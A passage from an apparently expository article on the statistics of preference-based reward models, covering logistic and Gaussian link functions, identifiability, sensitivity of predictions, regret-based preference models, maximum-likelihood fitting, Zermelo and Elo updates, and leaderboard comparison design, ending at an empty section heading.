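The implications don't run backwards, as three of the cases above illustrate. (For the polite and curt answers, assume that A beats D 97% of the time.)

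| Case | Weak form | Strong form | Additive under some curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who counts winning criteria | fails | fails | no |
| Joke that divides the raters | holds | fails | no |
| Politeness that disguises errors | holds | holds | no |

An analyst who finds a clear failure of the strong form can therefore stop comparing links, because no increasing curve, whether logistic, Gaussian or another, can repair it. The analyst needs a richer model, such as one with a separate noise level for each item or more than one number per answer. Comparing links is useful only when the strong form holds and the remaining question is how quickly the probabilities grow as the differences add up.

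### What the fitted number means

Now suppose that the assumptions hold and the link is known. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt still leave one quantity undetermined for every prompt. Zhao gives the proof, which takes one line. Let x be the prompt, and add any amount c(x) to the rewards of all its answers:

$$[r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

No preference probability changes, so no amount of data of this kind can reveal c(x).

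Choices between answers to the same prompt don't show whether one prompt received better answers than another. Suppose the answers to one prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, and the answers to another have rewards of 5 and 3. Subtracting 4 from both of the second prompt's rewards gives 1 and −1, which fit the choices equally well but make the first prompt's answers look better. In the HH-RLHF dataset, where no answer appears in more than one comparison, the labels alone would leave 160,000 such constants free. A trained reward model gives each answer a definite reward, but the relative levels across prompts come from the network's architecture, starting point and training, and can't be checked against the labels.

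This matters for some uses of the reward but not others. The constants cancel if a developer compares two policies by their average reward over the same prompts, with the same number of answers to each, but not if the policies answered different prompts. A rule such as "keep every answer with a reward above 0" also depends on the constants. Training a policy with a KL penalty does not, because adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Zhao shows that the constant drops out of the DPO loss for the same reason. To determine the constants, a developer would need another kind of data, such as absolute ratings or comparisons between answers to different prompts.

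Once the link is fixed and the noise scale is set to 1, the reward has a definite unit. Doubling all the rewards would change the predicted probabilities, so the data determine the size of the differences. A difference of 2 means an 88% preference under the logistic link and a 98% preference under the Gaussian link. A reward of 2 for a single answer means nothing outside the fit, and a difference of 2 does not carry over to another group of raters. If a second group has the same underlying opinions but twice the noise, the fitted difference becomes 1, and the predicted preference under the logistic link falls from 88% to 73%.

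Setting the noise scale to 1 usually loses nothing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, which arises when the training loss contains another term that depends on the reward, such as a penalty on large values. Rescaling the rewards then changes that term too, so a separate noise parameter becomes useful.

Reward differences are measured in units of noise, so their size reflects how consistently raters choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters prefer a draft with a corrected typo, the logistic gap is 2.9. If raters split 60 to 40 over two answers that recommend different medical treatments, the gap is only 0.4, though choosing the wrong treatment could do far more harm than a typo.

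### How one strong preference can swing another prediction

Additivity lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made, but it also spreads errors. Xu and Kankanhalli ask how much a small change in one pair's probability changes the prediction for another pair. In their main example, A beats B about 99% of the time and B beats C only 2% of the time. Both A and C are therefore far better than B, and the model has to infer which of the two is better.

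Suppose two training runs fit the data slightly differently, so that one puts P(A over B) at 0.9801 and the other at 0.9999. The logistic prediction for A over C comes from multiplying the odds:

1. At 0.9801, the odds of A over B are 49.25. The odds of B over C are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The product is 1.005, which gives A a probability of 0.50 against C.
2. At 0.9999, the odds of A over B are 9,999. The product is 204, which gives A a probability of 0.995.

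A change of two percentage points in one preference has turned a coin toss into a near-certainty. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second result in one place and 0.95 in another, but its own formula gives 0.995.) The Gaussian link reacts a little less:

| P(A over B) | P(A over C), logistic | P(A over C), Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

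The reason lies in the shape of the curves. Both are almost flat near 0 and 1, so a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in reward. On the logistic scale, going from 0.9801 to 0.9999 raises the difference between A and B from 3.9 to 9.2. The difference between B and C is −3.9, which brings the total back to the middle of the curve, where it's steep and a large change in reward makes a large change in probability. Writing F′ for the slope of the curve, the rate of change is

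$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{F'\big(r(A) - r(C)\big)}{F'\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)}$$

At 0.99, the rate is 22 for the logistic link and 14 for the Gaussian, so a small error in P(A over B) is multiplied by that factor. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that for every curve meeting their conditions, the rate can become arbitrarily large as the preferences approach certainty.

For the logistic link, by their formula, errors more than double in about 7% of the square of all possible values of p_AB and p_BC, and grow more than tenfold in about 0.3%. These shares would describe a real dataset only if its probabilities were spread evenly over the square. If A is strongly preferred to B and B to C, the prediction for A over C is close to 1 and barely changes with small errors in p_AB or p_BC.

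Raters can't easily supply the missing precision either. If the true probability that A beats B is 0.9801, A has a 13% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons, and a developer who saw that result could not tell 0.9801 from 0.9999. It takes less work to have raters compare A with C directly.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a trained language model. They built datasets of stated preferences about dogs, cats and birds, in which one animal beat a second in 99% of samples and the second beat a third at a rate they varied from 0 to 1. No sample compared the first animal with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on each dataset with DPO, then asked it 200 times for its preference. The learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. However, some of the swings occurred where the formula predicts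 no special sensitivity, and Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute these to biases in the language model and optimisation difficulties. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that preferences can shift abruptly in training than it is that additivity causes the shifts.

Another suggestion is to collect rankings of three or more answers, because the ranking version of the model is sensitive over a smaller region. However, that result applies to the probability of a complete ranking. Rewards fitted to rankings still predict pairwise preferences through the same logistic curve, so those predictions are as sensitive as before.

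### When raters compare sequences of actions

So far, each answer has had a single reward. In robotics and games, raters often compare two short clips of behaviour, each containing several actions. The developer must then decide how to score a whole clip before applying a link function. The score is usually the sum of the clip's rewards, called the *partial return*. Knox and colleagues propose using *regret* instead, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available.

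Let V\*(s) be the expected total reward from situation s onwards if every later decision is the best possible, and let Q\*(s, a) be the same total if the next action is a. The regret of a clip σ with situations s_t and actions a_t is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The best action has zero regret, and any worse one has positive regret. Under the logistic link, the two models are

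$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ over } \sigma_2) = F\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big) \quad\text{or}\quad F\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

The summed-reward and regret models can make very different predictions. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first. Switching between the logistic and Gaussian links would change few predictions this much.

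In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The car that is about to crash has the higher summed reward, because only the other car has lost any points so far.

Chance events also separate the models. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it gives 0. A rater who judges by summed reward prefers a clip of the gamble winning to a clip of declining, and a clip of declining to a clip of the gamble losing. The order would be the same if the prize were 9 points, even though the gamble would then lose points on average. So if raters follow this order without noise, their choices can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A rater who judges by regret ranks the winning and losing clips equally, because both show the same decision, and ranks them above declining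 only if the gamble is worth taking.

Summing rewards also makes the arbitrary zero a practical problem. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no preference between clips of equal length, but it may change the best behaviour if a task can end early. If the vehicle's reward is raised from −1 to +1 per step, for example, it does best by avoiding the goal for as long as possible. Regret avoids this problem because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regrets.

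To test which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught subjects the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid and asked them to compare clips. Removing subjects who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers scored each model by its average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the subject's actual choice. Assigning 50% to every choice gives a loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the choices made. Regret fits better, but most of the variation in these choices remains unexplained. When the researchers learned rewards from the preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often with small training sets, while both models reached it with large ones.

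Since this game involved no chance, its data couldn't separate regret from the *change in expected return*, which is the clip's summed reward plus the value of the situation where it ends, minus the value of the situation where it begins. The two measures differ only in sign when there are no chance events. When there are, the change in expected return also rises or falls with luck, while regret measures only the quality of the decisions.

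In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters follow a chosen model. The team overlaps with that of the earlier work, so these experiments aren't an independent check. Showing subjects each clip's summed reward or regret moved their preferences towards that measure, and so did teaching them to calculate it, with ten people in each group. When subjects learned the method in one game and then judged clips from another, only training in summed reward had a significant effect. Even so, untrained subjects' preferences fitted the regret model better than trained subjects' preferences fitted the summed-reward model.

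The wording of the question had a less consistent effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards summed reward, compared with asking which path they preferred. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant move towards regret. A later version added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. Asking about decision-making again produced no significant move towards regret. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to move choices towards change in expected return, but it moved them significantly only towards regret. With ten people per group, a null result is weak evidence that wording has no effect.

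The uncertainty about what human feedback measures is older than this work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two early methods that interpreted feedback differently. TAMER treated a person's feedback on an action as its value Q\*, while COACH treated it as an *advantage*, how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The *optimal* advantage compares the action with the best one available, so it is regret with the sign reversed. The regret model therefore has the same form as the summed-reward model, with optimal advantages in place of rewards. If raters judge by regret and the developer assumes summed reward, the fitted "rewards" will be optimal advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. If the fit is exact,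 the best behaviour stays the same, because each policy's expected total drops by the same amount, the value of the starting situation. But the fitted numbers no longer give the reward for each individual step.

Most chatbot training treats a complete answer as one action, which largely removes the difference between the models, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. The difference returns when raters compare unfinished stretches of a long conversation or of an AI agent's work. A developer who collects such comparisons has to decide whether a stretch that went badly through bad luck should rank below one that went well through good luck, and word the raters' instructions accordingly.

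## Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood

Once an analyst has chosen a link and decided what the rewards attach to, the rewards themselves have to come from the data. Software usually finds the maximum-likelihood rewards by minimising the *negative log-likelihood*. For any link F it is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log F\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.11 to this loss if the model gave the actual winner a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave the winner a 10% chance.

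From here on, σ(d) denotes the logistic curve, not the noise scale. Lambert points out that papers on language model training write the logistic loss in two equal forms, −log σ(d) and log(1 + e^(−d)). He also warns that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and the model gives A probability p of winning. The average probability it assigns to the actual choices is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so maximizing it would make the model predict that A always wins. Maximizing the average *log*-probability instead gives p = 0.75.

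### How hard each comparison pulls

Let d be the winner's reward minus the loser's. Each comparison pulls the winner's reward up and the loser's down with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope, which is F′(d)/F(d) for any link F. The logistic curve has slope σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so its pull is 1 − σ(d). For the Gaussian link, the pull is φ(d)/Φ(d), where φ is the standard normal density.

| Link | Pull | Upset (d = −4) | Even match (d = 0) | Expected win (d = 4) |
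|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 − σ(d) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian | φ(d)/Φ(d) | 4.23 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |

With the logistic link, the gradient of a pair's log-likelihood with respect to the score difference is the probability that the model gave to the losing answer, so it never exceeds 1. With the Gaussian link, the gradient keeps growing the further the losing answer's score is above the winner's, which makes the fit more sensitive to mislabelled pairs.

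### A fit by hand

Suppose raters compare each pair among three answers 100 times. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 80 times, and A beats C 85 times. Under the logistic link, rewards that match the first two percentages give A odds of 3 × 4 = 12 against C, or a 92% chance of winning. The observed rate is 85%, so no set of rewards matches all three percentages, and the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

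At the lowest point of the loss, the upward and downward pulls on each reward cancel. Under the logistic link this gives a simple rule: each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 160 comparisons and C lost 165. With x for the gap between A and B, and y for the gap between B and C,

$$\sigma(x) + \sigma(x+y) = 1.60 \qquad\qquad \sigma(y) + \sigma(x+y) = 1.65$$

Trial and error on a calculator gives x = 0.906 and y = 1.164. The Gaussian fit has no such shortcut, because its equations weight each pair's error by φ/(Φ(1 − Φ)), but a numerical search solves it in a few rounds.

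| | Observed | Logistic fit | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| B over C | 80% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| A over C | 85% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Gap between A and B | | 0.906 | 0.536 |
| Gap between B and C | | 1.164 | 0.690 |
| Negative log-likelihood | | 149.98 | 150.38 |

The logistic fit misses every percentage by the same 3.8 points. The Gaussian fit misses by 4.6, 4.5 and 4.0 points, and predicts 159.4 wins for A instead of 160. Otherwise the fits are nearly the same. Both logistic reward gaps are about 1.69 times the Gaussian ones, so the two sets of rewards differ mainly in their unit. The observed choices are only 1.5 times as probable under the logistic fit as under the Gaussian, which is little reason to prefer it. A test is needed to tell whether either fit misses by more than chance.

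### Why the search has one answer for scores but not for networks

A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest value. The loss for one comparison is convex if its second derivative is never negative. For the logistic link, the second derivative is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is always positive. For the Gaussian link, it is λ(d)(d + λ(d)), where λ(d) = φ(d)/Φ(d). This is also positive, because λ(d) is always larger than −d. The total loss is convex in the rewards because each d is a difference of two rewards and the total is a sum of convex losses. Different software should therefore produce the same rewards from the same data, if a finite solution exists.

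The loss is convex when log F is concave, and *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives the condition for a class of error distributions that includes the Gaussian. A link based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution does not meet this condition. Its loss grows only logarithmically with the size of a large upset, so the loss is concave in that region and the search can get stuck.

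Convexity also disappears when a neural network produces the rewards. For example, suppose a tiny network's reward difference for some pair is the product of two weights, w₁w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a difference of 1 and a logistic loss of 0.31. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss could be at most 0.31 there. Training runs that start from different weights can therefore end with different reward models, even on the same data. If a developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer, the rewards are again weighted sums, and the problem is convex in that layer's weights.

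### Answers that never lose

The minimum may also lie at infinity. Suppose raters compare a fourth answer, D, only with C, and D wins all ten times. Those comparisons add 1.27 to the logistic loss if D's reward is 2 above C's, 0.067 if it is 5 above, and 0.0005 if it is 10 above. A larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite reward for D is best. This is common in small samples, since an answer with a 90% chance of winning each comparison has a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

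L. R. Ford found in 1957 that a finite and unique fit exists if and only if, however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, which is called *strong connectivity*. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same whether we fix the arbitrary zero by making the rewards sum to zero or by another linear constraint. The Gaussian link requires the same condition.

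The condition can fail in two ways. If all the comparisons between two groups went one way, as with D against the rest, the gap between the groups grows without limit. If nobody compared the groups, the gap can take any value without changing the loss. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) observes that an analyst can check Ford's condition only after the results are in. Before collecting data, we can only estimate the chance that it will hold. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) studies this for general links. The range of the rewards is central to its analysis because strong items rarely lose to weak ones.

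The usual remedy is a *prior*, a distribution that describes plausible rewards before any data arrive. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, suggests treating all probabilities of beating an average item as equally likely. For an item with reward s, this multiplies the likelihood by σ(s)σ(−s), which has the same effect as adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an item with reward 0. An item that beats an average opponent ten times out of ten then counts as winning 11 out of 12, so its reward is log 11, or 2.40. An item that beats the same opponent 75 times out of 100 counts as winning 76 out of 102, which hardly changes its reward.

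A *ridge penalty* adds a multiple of the squared rewards to the loss, which Fang and colleagues note is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the same unbeaten item gets a reward of 1.63, which predicts that it would beat an average opponent 84% of the time, compared with 92% under Newman's prior. Ten wins out of ten are compatible with both predictions, so we can't tell from the data which is right. An unbeaten item's place at the top of a leaderboard may be partly an artefact of the prior.

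Another option is to cap the rewards. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) does this to guarantee that a best fit exists even if some items are not connected by comparisons. An unbeaten item then gets the maximum allowed reward.

*Early stopping* keeps the loss unchanged and ends the optimization before the rewards get large. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the gap between an unbeaten item and its opponents grows, so under plain gradient descent each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only about 2.3 to that gap. Software that stops when progress becomes slow has the same effect, even if the user didn't intend it. It may report a reward of 12 for an unbeaten item when a stricter stopping rule would have given 15.

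### Zermelo's iteration and the Elo update

Zermelo's 1929 method for chess tournaments needs nothing more than arithmetic. It uses the strengths v = e^r and the rule that predicted wins must equal actual wins. If W_i is item i's number of wins and n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, then

$$W_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j} \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(v_i + v_j)}$$

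The unknown strength v_i still appears on the right-hand side, so the equation doesn't yet give its value. Zermelo's method computes the right-hand side from the current guesses, takes the result as the new v_i, and repeats this for every item until the values settle. Each update raises the likelihood.

Newman rearranges the same equation so that wins and losses appear separately. With w_ij for the number of times i beat j, the update becomes

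$$v_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j/(v_i + v_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(v_i + v_j)}$$

Starting from equal strengths and updating A, B and C in turn, the two methods give these gaps for the three-answer data:

| | Zermelo: A to B | Zermelo: B to C | Newman: A to B | Newman: B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 0.299 | 1.049 | 0.511 | 1.315 |
| After 2 passes | 0.528 | 1.240 | 0.952 | 1.149 |
| After 3 passes | 0.676 | 1.234 | 0.901 | 1.166 |
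| Exact fit | 0.906 | 1.164 | 0.906 | 1.164 |

Newman found the new version more than a hundred times faster on some datasets. It also identifies unbeaten items in one step, because an item with no losses has a denominator of zero and its strength becomes infinite. Under Zermelo's version, that strength keeps increasing without limit. Newton's method is usually faster than either version for a small number of items, but the time for each step grows with the cube of the number of items.

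Newman's version may not converge if a programmer updates all the strengths at the same time. Suppose A beats B 75 times out of 100, so the correct ratio of strengths is 3. From equal strengths, a simultaneous update gives A a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1/3, a ratio of 9. The next update returns both to 1, and the ratio alternates between 9 and 1 forever. Updating A first and then using its new strength to update B gives the correct ratio immediately. In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) prove that one-at-a-time updates always converge from a starting point near the solution, while simultaneous updates may not. They conclude that most of the speed advantage comes from updating one item at a time. Zermelo's original version converges either way.

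The Elo system, also from chess, fits the logistic model one game at a time. After each game, a player's rating changes by

$$K \times (\text{result} - \text{predicted probability of winning})$$

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a fixed step size. For the winner, the term in brackets is 1 − σ(d), which is exactly the logistic pull. Elo is therefore a form of *stochastic gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks, applied to one comparison at a time. Elo ratings use a unit of about 1/174 of a log-odds unit, so the gap of 0.906 between A and B is 157 points. With K = 32, A would gain 9 points by beating B and lose 23 by losing.

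With a constant K, the ratings never settle, and recent games count for more than old ones. If two players start at 1500 and win one game each, the player who won the first ends on 1498.5 and the one who won the second on 1501.5. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time. Language models with fixed weights don't improve between votes, so it makes sense to fit all the comparisons together when ranking them on a leaderboard.

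### Leaderboards and reward models

These methods give every item its own free reward, which works well for leaderboards. Sun and colleagues cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, more than 26,000 for each model. With that much data, Ford's condition is rarely a problem and the fit needs little regularization from a prior.

In reward-model datasets such as HH-RLHF, free rewards would make every gap infinite, because each preferred answer won its only comparison.

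A reward model avoids this because one function produces all the rewards. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues trace to Springall (1973), that function is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. If a linear layer has 4,096 weights, the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF provide 39 for each weight. The fitted weights also determine the reward for any new answer.

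The rewards can still grow without limit if some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling all the weights then makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. This could realistically happen, because a large network has enough weights to memorise its training pairs. Lambert says developers most often train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Stopping after one pass also limits how far the reward differences can grow.

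Sun and colleagues prove that a basic neural network can, in principle, recover the right rewards. The network takes each prompt and answer as a fixed list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The theorem assumes that the true preference probabilities vary smoothly with the embedding and that training comes close to the lowest loss the network can reach. The predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The reward differences also converge over most of the embedding space, so the network learns the rewards up to an additive constant.

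This is reassuring about the method, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data to collect. The loss isn't convex in the weights, so training isn't guaranteed to come close to the lowest loss. The theorem's error bound also shrinks very slowly with more data when embeddings are long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and with the paper's smoothness and regularity constants set to 2 and 1, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data for an embedding of 10 numbers and 2²⁵¹ times as much for one of 1,000. Reward models work with far less data than that, presumably because preferences depend on the embedding in a much simpler way than the theorem allows for.

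### How much data a leaderboard needs

For free rewards the theory is more precise and can be described in terms of an electrical network. Each item is a junction, and each comparison is a wire between two junctions with conductance p(1 − p), where p is the pairwise preference probability, so an even match conducts best. The variance of the estimated gap between two items' rewards is approximately the *effective resistance* between them, which depends on every route connecting them through the network.

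In the three-answer data, the 100 direct comparisons between A and B have a total conductance of 20.5, and the indirect path through C adds 6.4, for a total of 26.9. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore 1/26.9, which gives a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.22 from the direct comparisons alone. The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.906 is 0.53 to 1.28, which corresponds to a preference of 63% to 78%.

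The choice of pairs to compare can matter as much as the number of comparisons. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 evenly matched models and is limited to 49,000 comparisons.

| Design | Comparisons per pair used | Largest standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 40 | 0.06 |
| Compare every model with one baseline | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Compare each model only with its predecessor | 1,000 | 0.44 |

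In the last design, the newest and oldest models are connected only through a chain of 49 links, and errors accumulate along it. The baseline design does nearly as well as comparing every pair, but only if the baseline is well chosen. If all the other models beat the baseline 99% of the time, each comparison with it gives 25 times less information, and the standard error rises to 0.45.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, turn this picture into a guarantee that covers all n items at once. If the rewards have a bounded range and the graph is well enough connected, then with high probability the error in every gap is at most a constant times

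$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

R_ij is the effective resistance between items i and j when each comparison is treated as a wire of conductance 1. The *spectral gap* λ₂ measures how well connected the whole graph is, and is small when the items fall into groups with few comparisons between them. A poorly connected graph can therefore weaken the guarantee even for two items that have been compared many times.

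Earlier results often required every item to have a similar number of comparisons, which is rare on real leaderboards because popular models collect far more votes. Han and colleagues require only a minimum chance of comparison for each pair. If a leaderboard picks pairs at random, even with very unequal chances, all the estimated score gaps become accurate as the number of items n grows, provided that n times the smallest chance grows faster than (log n)². That requires on the order of n(log n)² comparisons, only a logarithmic factor more than it takes to connect a random graph. In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave n(log n)³ as the best known figure, though Fang and colleagues list results that reach n log n when every pair has the same chance.

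The constants in these guarantees grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. For example, a comparison between items 5 log-odds units apart carries about 1/38 as much information about their gap as a comparison between items with equal rewards. The theory also assumes that the logistic link is correct and that the outcomes are independent once the pairs are chosen. Because the constants are unspecified, the standard errors above are more useful for planning a leaderboard.

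### Which pairs to compare

Lopsided pairs are a problem for reward models too. Because the curve is flat near 0 and 1, a one-percentage-point error in a predicted probability changes the reward difference by about 1 when the preference is 99%, compared with 0.04 for an even match. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare answers with fairly similar rewards. Yet they also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, arguing that the rewards of such answers differ more, so raters make fewer mistakes.

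The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different estimates. A leaderboard estimates a score for each model, and comparisons with opponents of similar strength are the most informative. A reward model estimates a weight for each feature, and comparing two nearly identical answers gives little information about those weights, even if raters split evenly. For a single feature under the logistic link, the information about its weight is the squared difference in the feature times p(1 − p). This is greatest when the rewards differ by about 2.4, which corresponds to a 92% preference.

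## Choosing between the logistic and the Gaussian curve

In the three-answer example, the logistic and Gaussian fits made nearly the same predictions, as they usually do. The curves differ more when one answer is much better than the other, and there a single wrong label can also move a Gaussian fit much further than a logistic one. For moderate preferences, the choice mostly depends on which calculations the user needs to do with the rewards.

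### How close the curves are

Rewards are in different units under the two links, so we need to rescale one set before comparing the curves. Multiplying Gaussian rewards by 1.702 minimizes the largest vertical distance between the curves. The Gaussian link then becomes Φ(d/1.702), with d in logistic units, and differs from the logistic link by less than 0.01 everywhere. The table gives the chance of an upset, where the worse answer wins.

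| Reward gap (logistic units) | Upset, logistic | Upset, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 770,000 |

One of the two places where the curves are furthest apart is a gap of 0.97. There the logistic link predicts that the better answer wins 72.5% of the time, and the Gaussian link predicts 71.6%. Suppose we knew that two answers were exactly this far apart and wanted to find out which curve raters follow. After n comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.449/√n. For the difference of 0.0095 to equal two standard errors, we need

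$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.449}{0.0095}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}000$$

Even after 9,000 comparisons, an analyst who picked whichever curve was closer to the observed share would be wrong 16% of the time. The curves are equally far apart near a reward gap of 3.5, but there an analyst needs only about 1,100 comparisons for the same error rate, because a share near 97% varies less by chance.

This calculation is optimistic, because nobody knows the gap in advance. With a single pair, both links can match any percentage exactly by adjusting the gap, so no amount of data can separate them. Separating them takes at least three answers, so that the additivity rule can predict one pair's percentage from the other two. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 92.3% of the time, and the Gaussian link predicts 93.5%. All three percentages have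 to be estimated from data, and their errors add up. Raters would need to compare each pair about 3,500 times, or make 10,500 comparisons in all, before the difference between the predictions reached two standard errors.

The average loss on new choices also barely distinguishes the two links. At a gap of 0.97, using the wrong curve raises the expected loss by about 0.0002 per comparison, while guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

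Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, describe the inverse curves as nearly proportional except in the tails, and say that a difference in fit is usually hard to see. Because the curves are not exactly proportional, no single factor converts rewards exactly from one link to the other. A preference of 75% corresponds to a logistic gap 1.63 times the Gaussian one, while for a preference of 99% the ratio is 1.98. The factor 1.702 is a compromise between these ratios. Since the ratio varies, the two fits can disagree about the relative size of two gaps even when they make almost the same predictions.

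### Stern's family of curves

Hal Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) places the logistic and Gaussian links in one family. It treats a comparison as a contest in which A and B score points, each at its own rate, and the first to reach a fixed target wins. The time taken to reach the target follows a gamma distribution, so each target gives a different paired-comparison model.

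If one point is enough to win, A wins with probability $v_A/(v_A + v_B)$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the scoring rates. This is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If the target is very large, each contestant's time to reach it is a sum of many short waiting times, so it is close to normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. With a target of two, A needs to win two of at most three points, which happens with probability q²(3 − 2q) if A wins each point with probability q. We can use these formulas to see how much the predictions vary across the family.

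| Points needed to win | A over C, from 75% and 80% | Chance that C beats A, from 99% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logistic) | 92.3% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 2 | 92.9% | 1 in 22,000 |
| No limit (Gaussian) | 93.5% | 1 in 610,000 |

Hamilton and colleagues state that fitted logistic and Gaussian models are usually very similar, citing Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) and work by Chambers and Cox from 1967. "Linear" in Stern's title means that the probability depends only on a difference of rewards.

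Ailon and Davidov are more cautious about the link function. They argue that analysts often have no realistic basis for assuming that they know the curve, and that the assumption can lead to a poor fit. The two positions are compatible, because the logistic and Gaussian curves can be almost indistinguishable while both differ noticeably from the curve that a given group of raters follows. A small difference in fit between them is therefore no evidence that either fits well.

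### Lopsided preferences

The two links differ most in the last column of the table above. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the logistic link multiplies the odds, 99 × 99, and predicts that C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons. The Gaussian link adds two gaps of 2.33 and predicts that this happens about 1.6 times in a million, roughly 60 times less often.

The reason is that the Gaussian tail shrinks faster than the logistic tail. Far from the centre, the logistic chance of an upset is approximately $e^{-d}$, where d is the reward gap in logistic units, so each extra unit divides the chance by about 2.7. The Gaussian chance falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, where x is the gap in Gaussian units, so each extra unit divides it by a larger number than the one before. When the gap grows from 6 to 8 logistic units, the logistic chance falls by a factor of about 7 and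 the Gaussian chance by a factor of about 160.

Direct comparisons of A with C would rarely show which prediction is right. Even if the logistic link is correct, raters would have to compare them about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of choosing C at least once. With human raters, a win for C at gaps this large is also more likely to be a slip than a real preference. If raters click on the wrong answer by accident 0.5% of the time, C wins about 50 times as often as the logistic link predicts and 3,000 times as often as the Gaussian link predicts. Adding an explicit error rate to the model accounts for these slips more directly than changing the link.

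### What one wrong label does

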